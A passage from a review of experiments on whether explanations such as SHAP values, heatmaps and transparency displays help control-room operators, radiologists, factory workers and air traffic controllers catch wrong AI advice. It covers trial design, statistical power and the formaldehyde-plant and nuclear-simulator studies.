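With a correlation of 0.3, giving each person five trials reduces the number of people needed from 93 to 41, and giving each person 20 trials reduces it to 32. No number of trials brings it below 28. If a crew decides together, the crew counts as one person in these formulas.

Repeated errors also change how people behave. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often. If a real system is wrong 2% of the time, a participant would have to review about 250 recommendations to see five errors, which would take more than 60 hours at 15 minutes each. Most trials therefore use a much higher error rate and probably overestimate how many errors operators would catch at work. A very high rate also changes what the trial tests, because an aid that is less than about 70% to 75% reliable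 may be worse than none, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes.

One trial can also affect the next. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people moved slightly less towards an AI system's advice after the system had made what looked to them like an obvious mistake. The first trial in which each person receives wrong advice is the closest to real work, so developers should report those first trials separately.

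Some effects are too small to detect in a trial of any realistic size. In the invented case, the explanation saves 9 units by preventing rejections of right advice. That saving would be cancelled if acceptance of wrong advice rose from 50% to 51.8%, which is one extra acceptance for about every 550 recommendations. Detecting that rise would take about 12,000 people per group, but a trial of ordinary size can still reveal a large harm.

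### Students, licensed operators and simulators

Large groups of participants are usually students or members of the public. Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the participants in the formaldehyde trial were students with an average age of 25. Testing students can show whether people can read a display, but it is less useful for predicting how often operators will catch an error, because that often depends on knowing how the plant should behave. People with little expertise tend to rely more on AI advice, particularly in hard tasks, though experts become complacent too.

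Licensed operators are scarce. *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes a validation of a Korean control room in which three crews each worked through seven scenarios. If one scenario included wrong advice and all three crews rejected it, the result would be encouraging but weak evidence, because three crews that each had only a 37% chance of rejecting the advice would still all reject it in one trial out of twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that crews accept a dangerous recommendation less than 5% of the time would take 59 rejections in a row.

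A reasonable plan is to have many students or trainees compare several displays, and then have a few licensed crews try the best one on the most dangerous errors. The crews' comments and actions may reveal a problem that no student would notice, such as advice that conflicts with a procedure.

Realism makes results more relevant but harder to compare. Operators in a full simulator can reach a good outcome by many paths, so two crews may soon face different situations. In some of their experiments, the NRC's researchers kept the runs similar by having a former licensed operator on the research team play the senior operator. Nathan Lau also warns in the NEA volume that simulators may not reproduce the plant's behaviour in severe accidents.

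No simulator can reproduce how rarely real systems fail. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that almost never fail come to underestimate the chance of an error. But participants in a trial expect something to go wrong. A long run of correct advice before the first error reduces this difference but does not remove it.

Habits also take time to form. An operator may study each explanation in the first week and ignore them all by the tenth. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time. Developers can bring the same operators back after several weeks of use and repeat the trial with new errors.

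### Monitoring after installation

Once the system is in service, the plant can record each recommendation, the explanation shown, what the operator did and how long the operator took. Engineers can later judge whether the recommendation was right, although they often cannot know what would have happened if the operator had decided differently. If operators accept nearly every recommendation, faster each month and without looking at other readings, they have probably stopped checking the recommendations.

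Such records contain too few errors to measure how well operators catch them. At four errors a year, a single plant would need about 23 years to collect 93. Deliberately giving operators false advice in a running plant would speed this up, but it would be dangerous.

Regular training is a safer source of data. Lau notes that licensed nuclear operators already spend several weeks a year in simulators (about five in the United States) and recommends recording their performance there in a standard form. The NRC's SACADA database already collects results from training scenarios. A plant could add a few trials in which the system gives wrong advice to each year's training, change the errors every time, and pool the results with other plants that use the same system. It should also repeat the trials after any update to the model or its display, because earlier results may no longer apply.

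## Experiments that separate the explanation from the advice

Few experiments give people the same advice with and without an explanation, and the clearest ones took place outside control rooms, with students, factory workers and doctors. Experiments with air traffic controllers are closer to plant operation, but most measured what controllers thought of the advice, not whether they caught bad advice.

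### SHAP values for checking alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran an early test in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They asked 159 people to judge whether a model's alerts were true or false, a task that resembles an operator's response to an alarm.

In the first experiment, 102 students on an introductory machine-learning course saw ten people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. Each student judged every case twice, first with the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. However, students may have stuck to their first answer when they judged a case again.

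The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, who judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results. Each participant saw SHAP values for half of the cases. Again, accuracy and mental effort did not differ significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

The SHAP values did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. In the first experiment, students relied most on the details of the case and next on the confidence score. When the SHAP values looked sensible, students took this as a sign that the alert was true. But a false alert can also have a sensible explanation. For example, a university degree is a good reason to predict a high income, even for someone whose income is not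 high.

The participants were not experts in the subject, and the published accuracy combines true and false alerts. An improvement on false alerts could therefore have cancelled out a loss on true ones.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations clearly helped experienced staff. At a Siemens factory, every worker on a shift checked 200 images of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 judgements in all. They all saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score.

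In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
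| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Wrong advice overruled** | **86.4%** | **96.9%** | **57.7%** | **50.8%** |

The AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. Factory workers with heatmaps did better on every measure and took no longer, about five seconds per image. Almost three quarters of them also did better than the AI system alone.

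The results for radiologists are less reassuring. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the improvement came from healthy X-rays, where accuracy must have risen from about 68% to 77%. With heatmaps, they followed more of the right advice but overruled less of the wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the fall in overruling, so it may be due to chance. If the fall is real and a fifth of the advice is wrong, the heatmap does more harm than good when following wrong advice is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A missed lesion could easily be that much more harmful than a false alarm.

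A factory worker can check a heatmap by looking at the product, whether or not the model is right. If the heatmap highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing.

A ranking of sensors rarely allows such a check. An operator who sees nitrogen flow at the top of the list still needs separate evidence, such as the tank pressure, to tell a real fault from a failed meter. Highlighted X-rays allow a partial check, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted area but still has to judge whether a shadow is a lesion.

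The heatmap also shows workers where to look, whereas the score applies to the whole image. That advantage has little to do with explanation. A plain box around the suspected defect might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not include one.

### Prescriptions and diversions

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no such benefit among 86 intensive-care doctors, who chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. The doctors saw some cases without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and a simple explanation.

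The AI recommendation shifted the doctors' prescriptions, but the explanation did not shift them further. Doctors' own reports of how useful the explanation was also did not predict whether it had influenced them. The study measured influence, not whether the doses were right, so it does not show whether an explanation would help a doctor catch a dangerous recommendation.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) varied the kind of support instead of adding reasons to a recommendation. Thirty-two professional pilots worked through realistic scenarios in which they might have to divert to another airport. One kind of support recommended an airport, and the other, called continuous support, helped pilots throughout the decision.

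A pilot who starts with a recommendation has to work backwards to decide whether it is justified. Continuous support helped pilots work forwards from the situation to a choice and consider more factors that the system did not cover. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. The study did not compare explained with unexplained advice, but the results suggest that information may be more useful for helping a person form a judgement than for justifying a finished recommendation.

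### Results across many experiments

Combining many experiments can show whether explanations help on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

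People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were about 55% accurate on the reviews and reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Plant operators may therefore catch more errors in familiar upsets than in rare ones, where they need the most help.

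The newest synthesis is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

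That is weak evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. The analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for testing many factors at once. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits from AI. The synthesis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it covers few systems like those that produce SHAP charts in a plant.

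### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers, like plant operators, watch a display of a changing process, predict problems and act before a deadline. In most of these experiments, the problem is a conflict, in which two aircraft will pass too close to each other unless one turns, climbs or descends.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, gave controllers in Italy and Sweden recommended turns with three levels of detail:

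- a line showing the new heading
- the line and a diagram of which speeds and headings would be safe
- the line, the diagram and a text that included the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft

The advice also varied. Some of it imitated the individual controller's solutions, some imitated the group's, and some came from an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences. The analysis covers 32 controllers, each of whom responded to 18 recommendations.

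Westin and colleagues had expected more detail to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They found no significant overall effect of detail, and the trend went the other way. Their explanation is that controllers who know the target distance can compare it with the one they prefer. In one scenario with full detail, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimiser's typically left its advice unchanged. The others typically changed the distance by 2.57 nautical miles, about half the usual minimum of 5.

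Explanations that reduce acceptance can be useful if they lead people to reject bad recommendations. This trial cannot show whether the controllers did so, because it varied how well the advice matched their preferences, not whether it was safe. Each controller also saw only two basic conflicts, repeatedly.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared showing a solution alone with showing it alongside a heatmap. The 21 participants were 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. The heatmap showed the alternative routes the software had tried, rather than feature attributions. Safe routes were green and unsafe ones were red, so a controller could see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

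Brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). But the heatmap did not change how much they expected the system to improve their work. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the solution alone, because they worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information. They thought the heatmap would be more useful in training and planning.

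The study did not test whether the heatmap improved the controllers' decisions, or whether they would have noticed a wrong solution. Lower workload could mean the heatmap made the solution easier to check, or that participants checked it less. The p-values for both significant results are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and each participant completed only one scored scenario with each display.

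A simulation published in 2025, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, did examine wrong advice. It distinguishes higher-degree automation, which does more of the decision for the person, from lower-degree automation. Providing both could help people when only the higher-degree automation failed, but could make things worse when both failed. The methanol tank's failed flow sensor poses the same danger, because it corrupts both the advice and the accompanying SHAP chart.

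Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied how controllers use explanations expressed in the controllers' own terms. UK controllers watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent had taken into account. One agent, Falcon, also displayed its complete plans, while the simpler agent, Hawk, decided only one instruction at a time.

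The controllers used the marked aircraft to find errors. In one case, Hawk was keeping a faster aircraft away from a slower one ahead of it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could not work out why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They learned more from Falcon's plans, but one comment was that there was "a lot to interpret".

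Marking another aircraft is a kind of attribution, since it shows which inputs mattered. The marking was useful because the controllers could see that aircraft on the same screen and knew how to judge the risk. But these findings are preliminary and come from people who were only watching. Nobody measured how many errors they would have missed without the markings.

Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes another test that is unlikely to fill this gap. Eight experienced controllers in France worked with conflict detection alone, with detection plus advice from AI, and with detection plus advice from rules based on expert judgement. The organisers had not yet released results. The comparison can show whether advice helps, but no condition separates an explanation from the advice.

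### Grid operators and train dispatchers

Research with grid operators has so far produced mainly designs, guidelines and test plans. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and uses a tool called GridOptions to recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. Koster found that the tool communicates in only one direction, and designed displays that would let operators and the software work out a plan together. Experts commented on the designs, but we cannot tell from their comments whether operators would make better decisions. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) continue this design work in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*.

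Checking advice in a control room can take a long time. In an Australian study, *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of two grid operators during training. Each workstation had seven main screens. One operator spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm, moving between the alarm list, a network diagram, the electricity market system and the control system. If checking a recommendation takes as long, an operator will be tempted to skip it. An explanation that put the relevant readings from all four systems in one place could save most of that time, even if it added no new information.

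Larger tests may follow. AI4REALNET, a project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has a test plan with 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The plan includes simulated failures and cyberattacks, and measures operators' workload and trust. It could show how operators respond when the AI is wrong, if some of them receive the same advice without an explanation.

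Zieger and Richta (2025) describe a pilot already under way at DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail network. Software could already detect when trains would get in each other's way, but dispatchers relied on experience to decide which train should wait. The new system recommends what to do. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation, and that hard-wired protections in the signalling prevent unsafe movements whatever the dispatcher decides. A bad recommendation should therefore cause delays rather than a collision, so dispatchers need to check less than an operator with a nearly full methanol tank.

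Schneider (2026) proposes a dispatching method that avoids machine learning, so that dispatchers can inspect the reason for each decision and adjust the rules within limits. A pilot in a simulated railway covered five scenarios. Only a trial with dispatchers could show whether they would use these reasons to catch mistakes.

### Whether the person can check the advice

The best account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the advice without too much time or effort, as Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability*. They point out that most explanations show how the AI reached its answer, which often doesn't help a person decide whether the answer is right.

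A simple calculation shows what counts as an acceptable cost. Suppose advice is wrong with probability q, a check catches a fraction d of the errors, and each uncaught error costs H. If the check never leads the person to reject right advice, it is worth making when its own cost c satisfies

c < q × d × H

If 10% of the advice is wrong and each error causes a loss of 50 units, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth at most 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 units, and one that catches 10% is worth at most 0.5. An explanation can help by making the check more effective, which raises d, or quicker, which lowers c. A SHAP chart does neither if it takes a minute to read and helps operators catch few errors.

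Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) directly tested the role of the effort of checking in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice in hard mazes, where checking the answer unaided took a lot of effort. They made little difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer without them. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

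The account fits the other experiments fairly well. Factory workers could check a highlighted component in seconds, and they caught more of the AI's errors. The students with SHAP values could check whether the model's reasons were sensible but not whether its answer was correct, and they did no better.

Some results are harder to explain. The radiologists could also look at the highlighted area, yet they overruled less of the wrong advice. This may be because a heatmap helps with a lesion the AI has wrongly reported but does little to help find one it has missed. But the factory heatmaps had the same limitation, and the workers still overruled more errors.

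Explanations can also help even when people don't check individual cases. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that telling people beforehand which information an imperfect aid used made them follow it more and perform better in a simplified ship-collision task. When an aid is usually right, persuading people to follow it can be enough to produce such a gain.

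The reasoning may also be circular, because an explanation is easily called checkable after an experiment has shown that it helped. The factory and SHAP studies also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, as well as in how easily people could check the advice. The maze experiments avoid these problems, but a maze contains everything needed to check the answer, while control room operators may be relying on a failed sensor. A fairer test for plants would compare a SHAP chart with a pressure trend when a failed sensor has made the advice wrong.

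## Experiments in plant control rooms

Plant operators have taken part in few experiments of this kind. The main ones are three experiments in nuclear simulators, which varied how much crews could see of what the automation was doing, and a trial at the simulated formaldehyde plant, which compared people with and without an AI recommendation system. None of these compared a SHAP chart with a pressure trend.

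### Nuclear crews and visible automation

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant acts without asking the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list five kinds:

- **Controllers** regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- **Programs** switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.
- **Limitations** keep the plant within its operating values.
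- **Protections** keep it within its safety limits.
- **Interlocks** block certain actions in safety-critical situations.

An operator who doesn't know that an automatic system has acted can easily misread the plant. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, illustrate the danger with two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In each, a faulty sensor led flight software to push the nose down. The pilots had no way to tell what the software was doing, and their manual did not mention it. But hidden automation can also work well, as with electronic stability control in cars, which acts silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

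*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether visible automation helps. Licensed crews worked in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole plant. Two of the experiments made the five kinds of component automation visible. In the other, software carried out the procedure steps for a reactor start-up, and extra screens showed its activity.

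The table gives the effects of greater transparency, as summarised in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

| | First component experiment | Second component experiment | Start-up experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference | Better | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | Lower | No difference |
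| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | Better | No difference |
| **Detecting process deviations** | **Better** | **Better** | **Worse** |

In the component experiments, the displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and the system gave spoken messages. Crews responded faster to both minor and major upsets. Situation awareness improved only when the messages included what equipment had failed and why.

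That result is the closest the three experiments came to testing an explanation, and it favours giving reasons. But the reasons were about equipment, whereas a feature attribution is about a model. Also, the crews rated their own awareness with SART, which may measure confidence instead.

Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) reported a less positive result for the first experiment in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, an earlier account of what appear to be the same two experiments. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, with or without graphical and verbal feedback about the automation. The first experiment showed no clear effect on the joint performance of operators and automation, but led the researchers to change the interface design. The second showed a clear benefit. If these are the same experiments,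 the benefit in the first depends on how one measures performance.

### Why the start-up screens did not help

The start-up experiment took place in 2009 at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. The automation brought the reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring. The operators stepped in when a system failed. The extra screens showed the current step, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. Without the screens, operators had to work out the state of the plant from ordinary readings.

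Crews with the screens noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

Other differences could also explain the result. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios in the same experiment, which makes the effect of the screens harder to isolate.

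The screens may also have had little to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, using video, interviews, simulator logs and a process expert's judgement. They classed 127 cases as normal and 17 as cases where operators had probably lost track. After examining those 17, they concluded that the drop in performance they had expected from so much automation had not occurred.

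The three experiments therefore do not show whether the start-up screens failed because of the type of automation, the screens' position or the crews' lack of practice. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that transparency seems to help with component automation, and that designers should not assume it will help with automation that acts more like an independent agent.

A panel of SHAP values would probably resemble the start-up screens more than the component displays, because it is separate from the plant diagram and describes software. Designers could reduce the risk by putting the information next to the equipment it concerns. For the methanol tank, the display could highlight the nitrogen flow meter whenever a recommendation depends heavily on its reading.

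### The main model of transparency

Designers who want to make automation visible often use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2014. It divides the information into three levels. For the methanol tank, they might be:

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state and plan | "Switching to the backup nitrogen supply" |
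| 2 | Its reasons | "The primary supply has failed" |
| 3 | The expected outcome and the uncertainty | "Pressure should recover in 4 minutes (80% likely)" |

Eight of the 17 transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used this model. But Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to accept the model as verified or validated.

Their first objection is that researchers have implemented the model inconsistently. Displays that supposedly follow the model assign different information to the same level, even when they come from the laboratory that developed it. Some designs place information at a different level from the one in their own specification. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore test different things.

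The results are also uneven. Task performance sometimes improved with each level, as the model predicts, and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak, or limited to some aspects of it. Some effects on trust were convincing, while others appeared only in particular blocks of trials. Few studies reported situation awareness, and those that did found small effects or none. Skraaning and colleagues add that a baseline condition would have tested the model's predictions more thoroughly.

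The objections concern one model, and the wider evidence is more encouraging. In six of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people had to respond to proposals from an automated system. In three of the six, greater transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. Workload did not rise in any of the six, though some people took longer to respond.

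Those three results matter because they include wrong advice. But most of the tasks involved choosing plans for unmanned vehicles, where participants could check each proposal against known constraints such as fuel and speed. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the subject. The reviewers also could not calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too differently.

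### Explanations for nuclear diagnosis

None of the three nuclear experiments showed crews a feature attribution. Skraaning and colleagues discuss attributions as one way to explain models that are too complex to understand directly, and note that such methods were originally for developers. For future nuclear plants, they describe a compromise between showing operators everything and showing them nothing, in which operators would get a simplified rationale that helps them justify the system's decisions and build trust in it. They had not found an established method for designing such displays.

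Building trust is risky if the system can be wrong. A wrong diagnosis can come with a persuasive rationale, just as the language models in the study by Raval and colleagues wrote fluent justifications for most of the wrong actions they were given. A developer who claims that SHAP will give reactor operators justified trust in a diagnosis needs to show that operators reject more wrong diagnoses with the SHAP values than without them.

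Tests of other nuclear support systems do not answer this question. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision times each fell by 25%, accuracy rose by 18%, and the students reported less mental workload. However, the system both filtered out irrelevant alarms and symptoms and narrowed the choice of procedure, so these gains do not show the value of an explanation. The experiment did not measure situation awareness.

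A newer system by Kang and Lee (2022) supports the first response to a nuclear emergency. In scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95%. That could free operators to think, but it could also remove the steps where they would have noticed a mistake.

Language-model assistants also need to be tested with operators running a plant. Kim measured how often language models diagnosed faults correctly, and Klymenko examined whether the models' explanations matched the evidence. Neither study had operators use the output to run a plant, so neither can show whether operators would catch the models' errors.

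### The formaldehyde-plant trial

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested their decision support system with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked without the system and 25 with it. Both groups had the same plant displays, alarm list and on-screen procedures. The group with the system also had a suggestion box, which showed the recommended actions, the suspected fault and its possible consequences. An acknowledgement button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

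Each person worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, two with nitrogen faults and one with a fault in the heat recovery section.

| Measure | Aided group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Speed of response, nitrogen scenarios | Faster |
| Speed of response, heat recovery scenario | No significant difference |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower |
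| Situation awareness, live questions (SPAM) | Lower |
| Situation awareness, questionnaire (SART) | No significant difference |

The performance analysis covered 21 people from each group. It measured how long they took to switch the relevant control to manual and to set the right value, and how long the low-pressure alarm took to clear. The aided group did significantly better in both nitrogen scenarios.

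The overall grades compared participants with each other. The fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". About half would therefore receive a "poor" grade even if all of them had kept the tank safe. The grades show that the aided group was faster, but not how many accidents the system would prevent.

Abbas and colleagues analysed the same trial and found almost no difference between the two groups in how often they recovered the plant or how serious the consequences were. The system seems to have helped people act sooner without clearly changing how often they succeeded. Acting sooner could still matter in a faster upset, such as one in a nearly full tank.

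The heat recovery scenario was the most complex, and a second critical alarm brought a flood of others. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour varied too widely for a difference to show. Abbas and colleagues observed that participants with the system struggled to recover the plant during the flood and to follow the recommended values precisely. They nevertheless describe the system as particularly useful when operators face too much information, though the trial gives little support for that claim.

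**Workload.** The trial's evidence that the system reduced workload is also weak. Only one of the six NASA-TLX scales, frustration, differed significantly. If the system had no effect and the six scales were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 26%. A system that tells people what to do could plausibly reduce frustration, but that is not the same as reducing mental effort.

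Smartwatch data from 31 participants showed a somewhat lower heart rate in the aided group (p = 0.05 in one statistical test and 0.09 in another). Skin temperature and electrical conductance did not differ significantly. The researchers did not adjust for differences between individuals, whose normal heart rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the task.

**Situation awareness.** The aided group scored lower on the live questions overall, and on those about monitoring the plant and intervening in it. The difference on questions about planning was not significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the aided group relied too much on the system, while those who followed the longer procedures learned more about the situation from them.

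Eye-tracking and computer logs fit that explanation. People with the AI system looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, and opened fewer of the screens that show each part of the plant. But part of the fall could come from the timing of the live questions, which differed for the group with the AI system, according to the dataset's description in *Experiment data*.

For now, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the system mainly for situations where operators lack the time to use procedures. When there is more time, they suggest that operators work through the procedures to gain a better understanding. This is a reasonable way to limit the loss of awareness, but the trial did not test it. In a plant, someone would also have to decide during an upset whether there was enough time to use the procedures.

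### Two accounts of situation awareness

The abstract and conclusion of Abbas and colleagues report that situation awareness increased with the system. Their own results show the opposite.

| | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total participants given | 48 | 47 |
| Group sizes given | 23 and 25 | 23 and 25 |
| Analysis | Significance tests | Mainly charts and correlations of scores averaged over the scenarios |
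| Live questions | Significantly lower with the system | Lower with the system |
| Questionnaire | No significant difference | Lower with the system |
| **Conclusion about awareness** | **It fell** | **It rose (abstract and conclusion) or fell (discussion)** |

The group sizes add up to 48, so the figure of 47 is probably a slip or reflects one missing record. Both papers describe the same trial, so they cannot count as two independent experiments with conflicting results. On a fair reading, there is no good evidence that awareness rose and some evidence that it fell.

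The claim of a rise may come from differences within the aided group. People who followed the suggested values more closely tended to score higher on the live questions, as did those who found the system easier to understand. But more capable participants may have been better at both following the advice and understanding the plant. Abbas and colleagues looked at dozens of measures and highlighted correlations above 0.4. With 25 people, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated measures would reach that level by chance.

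Some participants followed only the system's written advice, some also used its exact values, some relied on the procedures, and some checked the advice against the procedures. Abbas and colleagues compared one person who made such checks with one who relied on the system. The person who checked took longer to recover the plant and had more alarms and more severe consequences.

Two people are far too few to show that checking caused the difference. But the example illustrates a problem with judging operators mainly by speed when the advice is good, because checking then slows them down with no visible benefit.

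Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict which participants would fail, using only plant readings, alarms and records of what people did on the screens. It was 95.8% accurate in the scenario with the alarm flood, and its predictions often came well before the failure. They propose using such predictions to offer more help or, with the operator's consent, to let the software take over. They have not yet tested this with new participants. Such a system would also need to account for wrong advice, because the model may predict failure for an operator who is right to reject a recommendation.

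### Paper procedures and better alarms

The trial was part of a larger experiment with 92 people. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, compared four combinations of alarms and procedures at the same simulated plant:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures and advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | Paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper |
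| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, plus the AI system |

The plant had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones. In the last three groups, yellow, orange and red marked low, medium and high priority. The paper booklet had a table of contents and yellow tags for each section of the plant, while the on-screen version let people choose a section and then an alarm. Both described the steps in much the same way, from troubleshooting to taking action and checking the result.

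People with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated the support from their procedures slightly higher, on average, than the other groups did. Moving the procedures to a screen or adding AI therefore did not make people feel better supported by the procedures. The group with paper procedures was also the only one whose ratings of the alarm colours stayed consistent across the three scenarios.

This finding is about opinions, and the difference was small. It doesn't show that paper led to better decisions, or that a plant should remove its on-screen procedures. But it is a reason not to assume that paper is worse. A plant considering an AI system could first test clearer alarms and a well-organised booklet, which are much easier to maintain than an influence diagram.

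The experiment can compare working with the AI recommendation system to working without it, but it can't isolate the value of the explanations, because no group received the recommendations without the reasons.

### Was any of the advice wrong?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report no trials with deliberately wrong advice. The system did make two mistakes during the scenarios, one in its first diagnosis of the failed primary nitrogen supply and one in its first recommendation in the heat recovery scenario.

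These mistakes are a weak test of the operator's judgement because the system itself corrected both. Participants could do well by waiting for the next suggestion and following it. The published results also do not show whether anyone noticed either mistake before the system corrected it.

Abbas and colleagues scored the aided group in a way that makes it even harder to learn about wrong advice. They treated the recommended values as optimal and counted any difference between those values and a participant's setting as human error. In support, they note that participants with larger differences tended to have worse outcomes. But participants who struggle with the plant may depart from the advice and also get bad results, even if the advice is not optimal.

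That scoring would fail in the case of the stuck flow sensor, where following the advice would push the tank above its safe pressure. An operator who looked at the pressure and left the automatic controller on would have made the right decision, and the score would record it as an error.

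## Experiments with ship navigators

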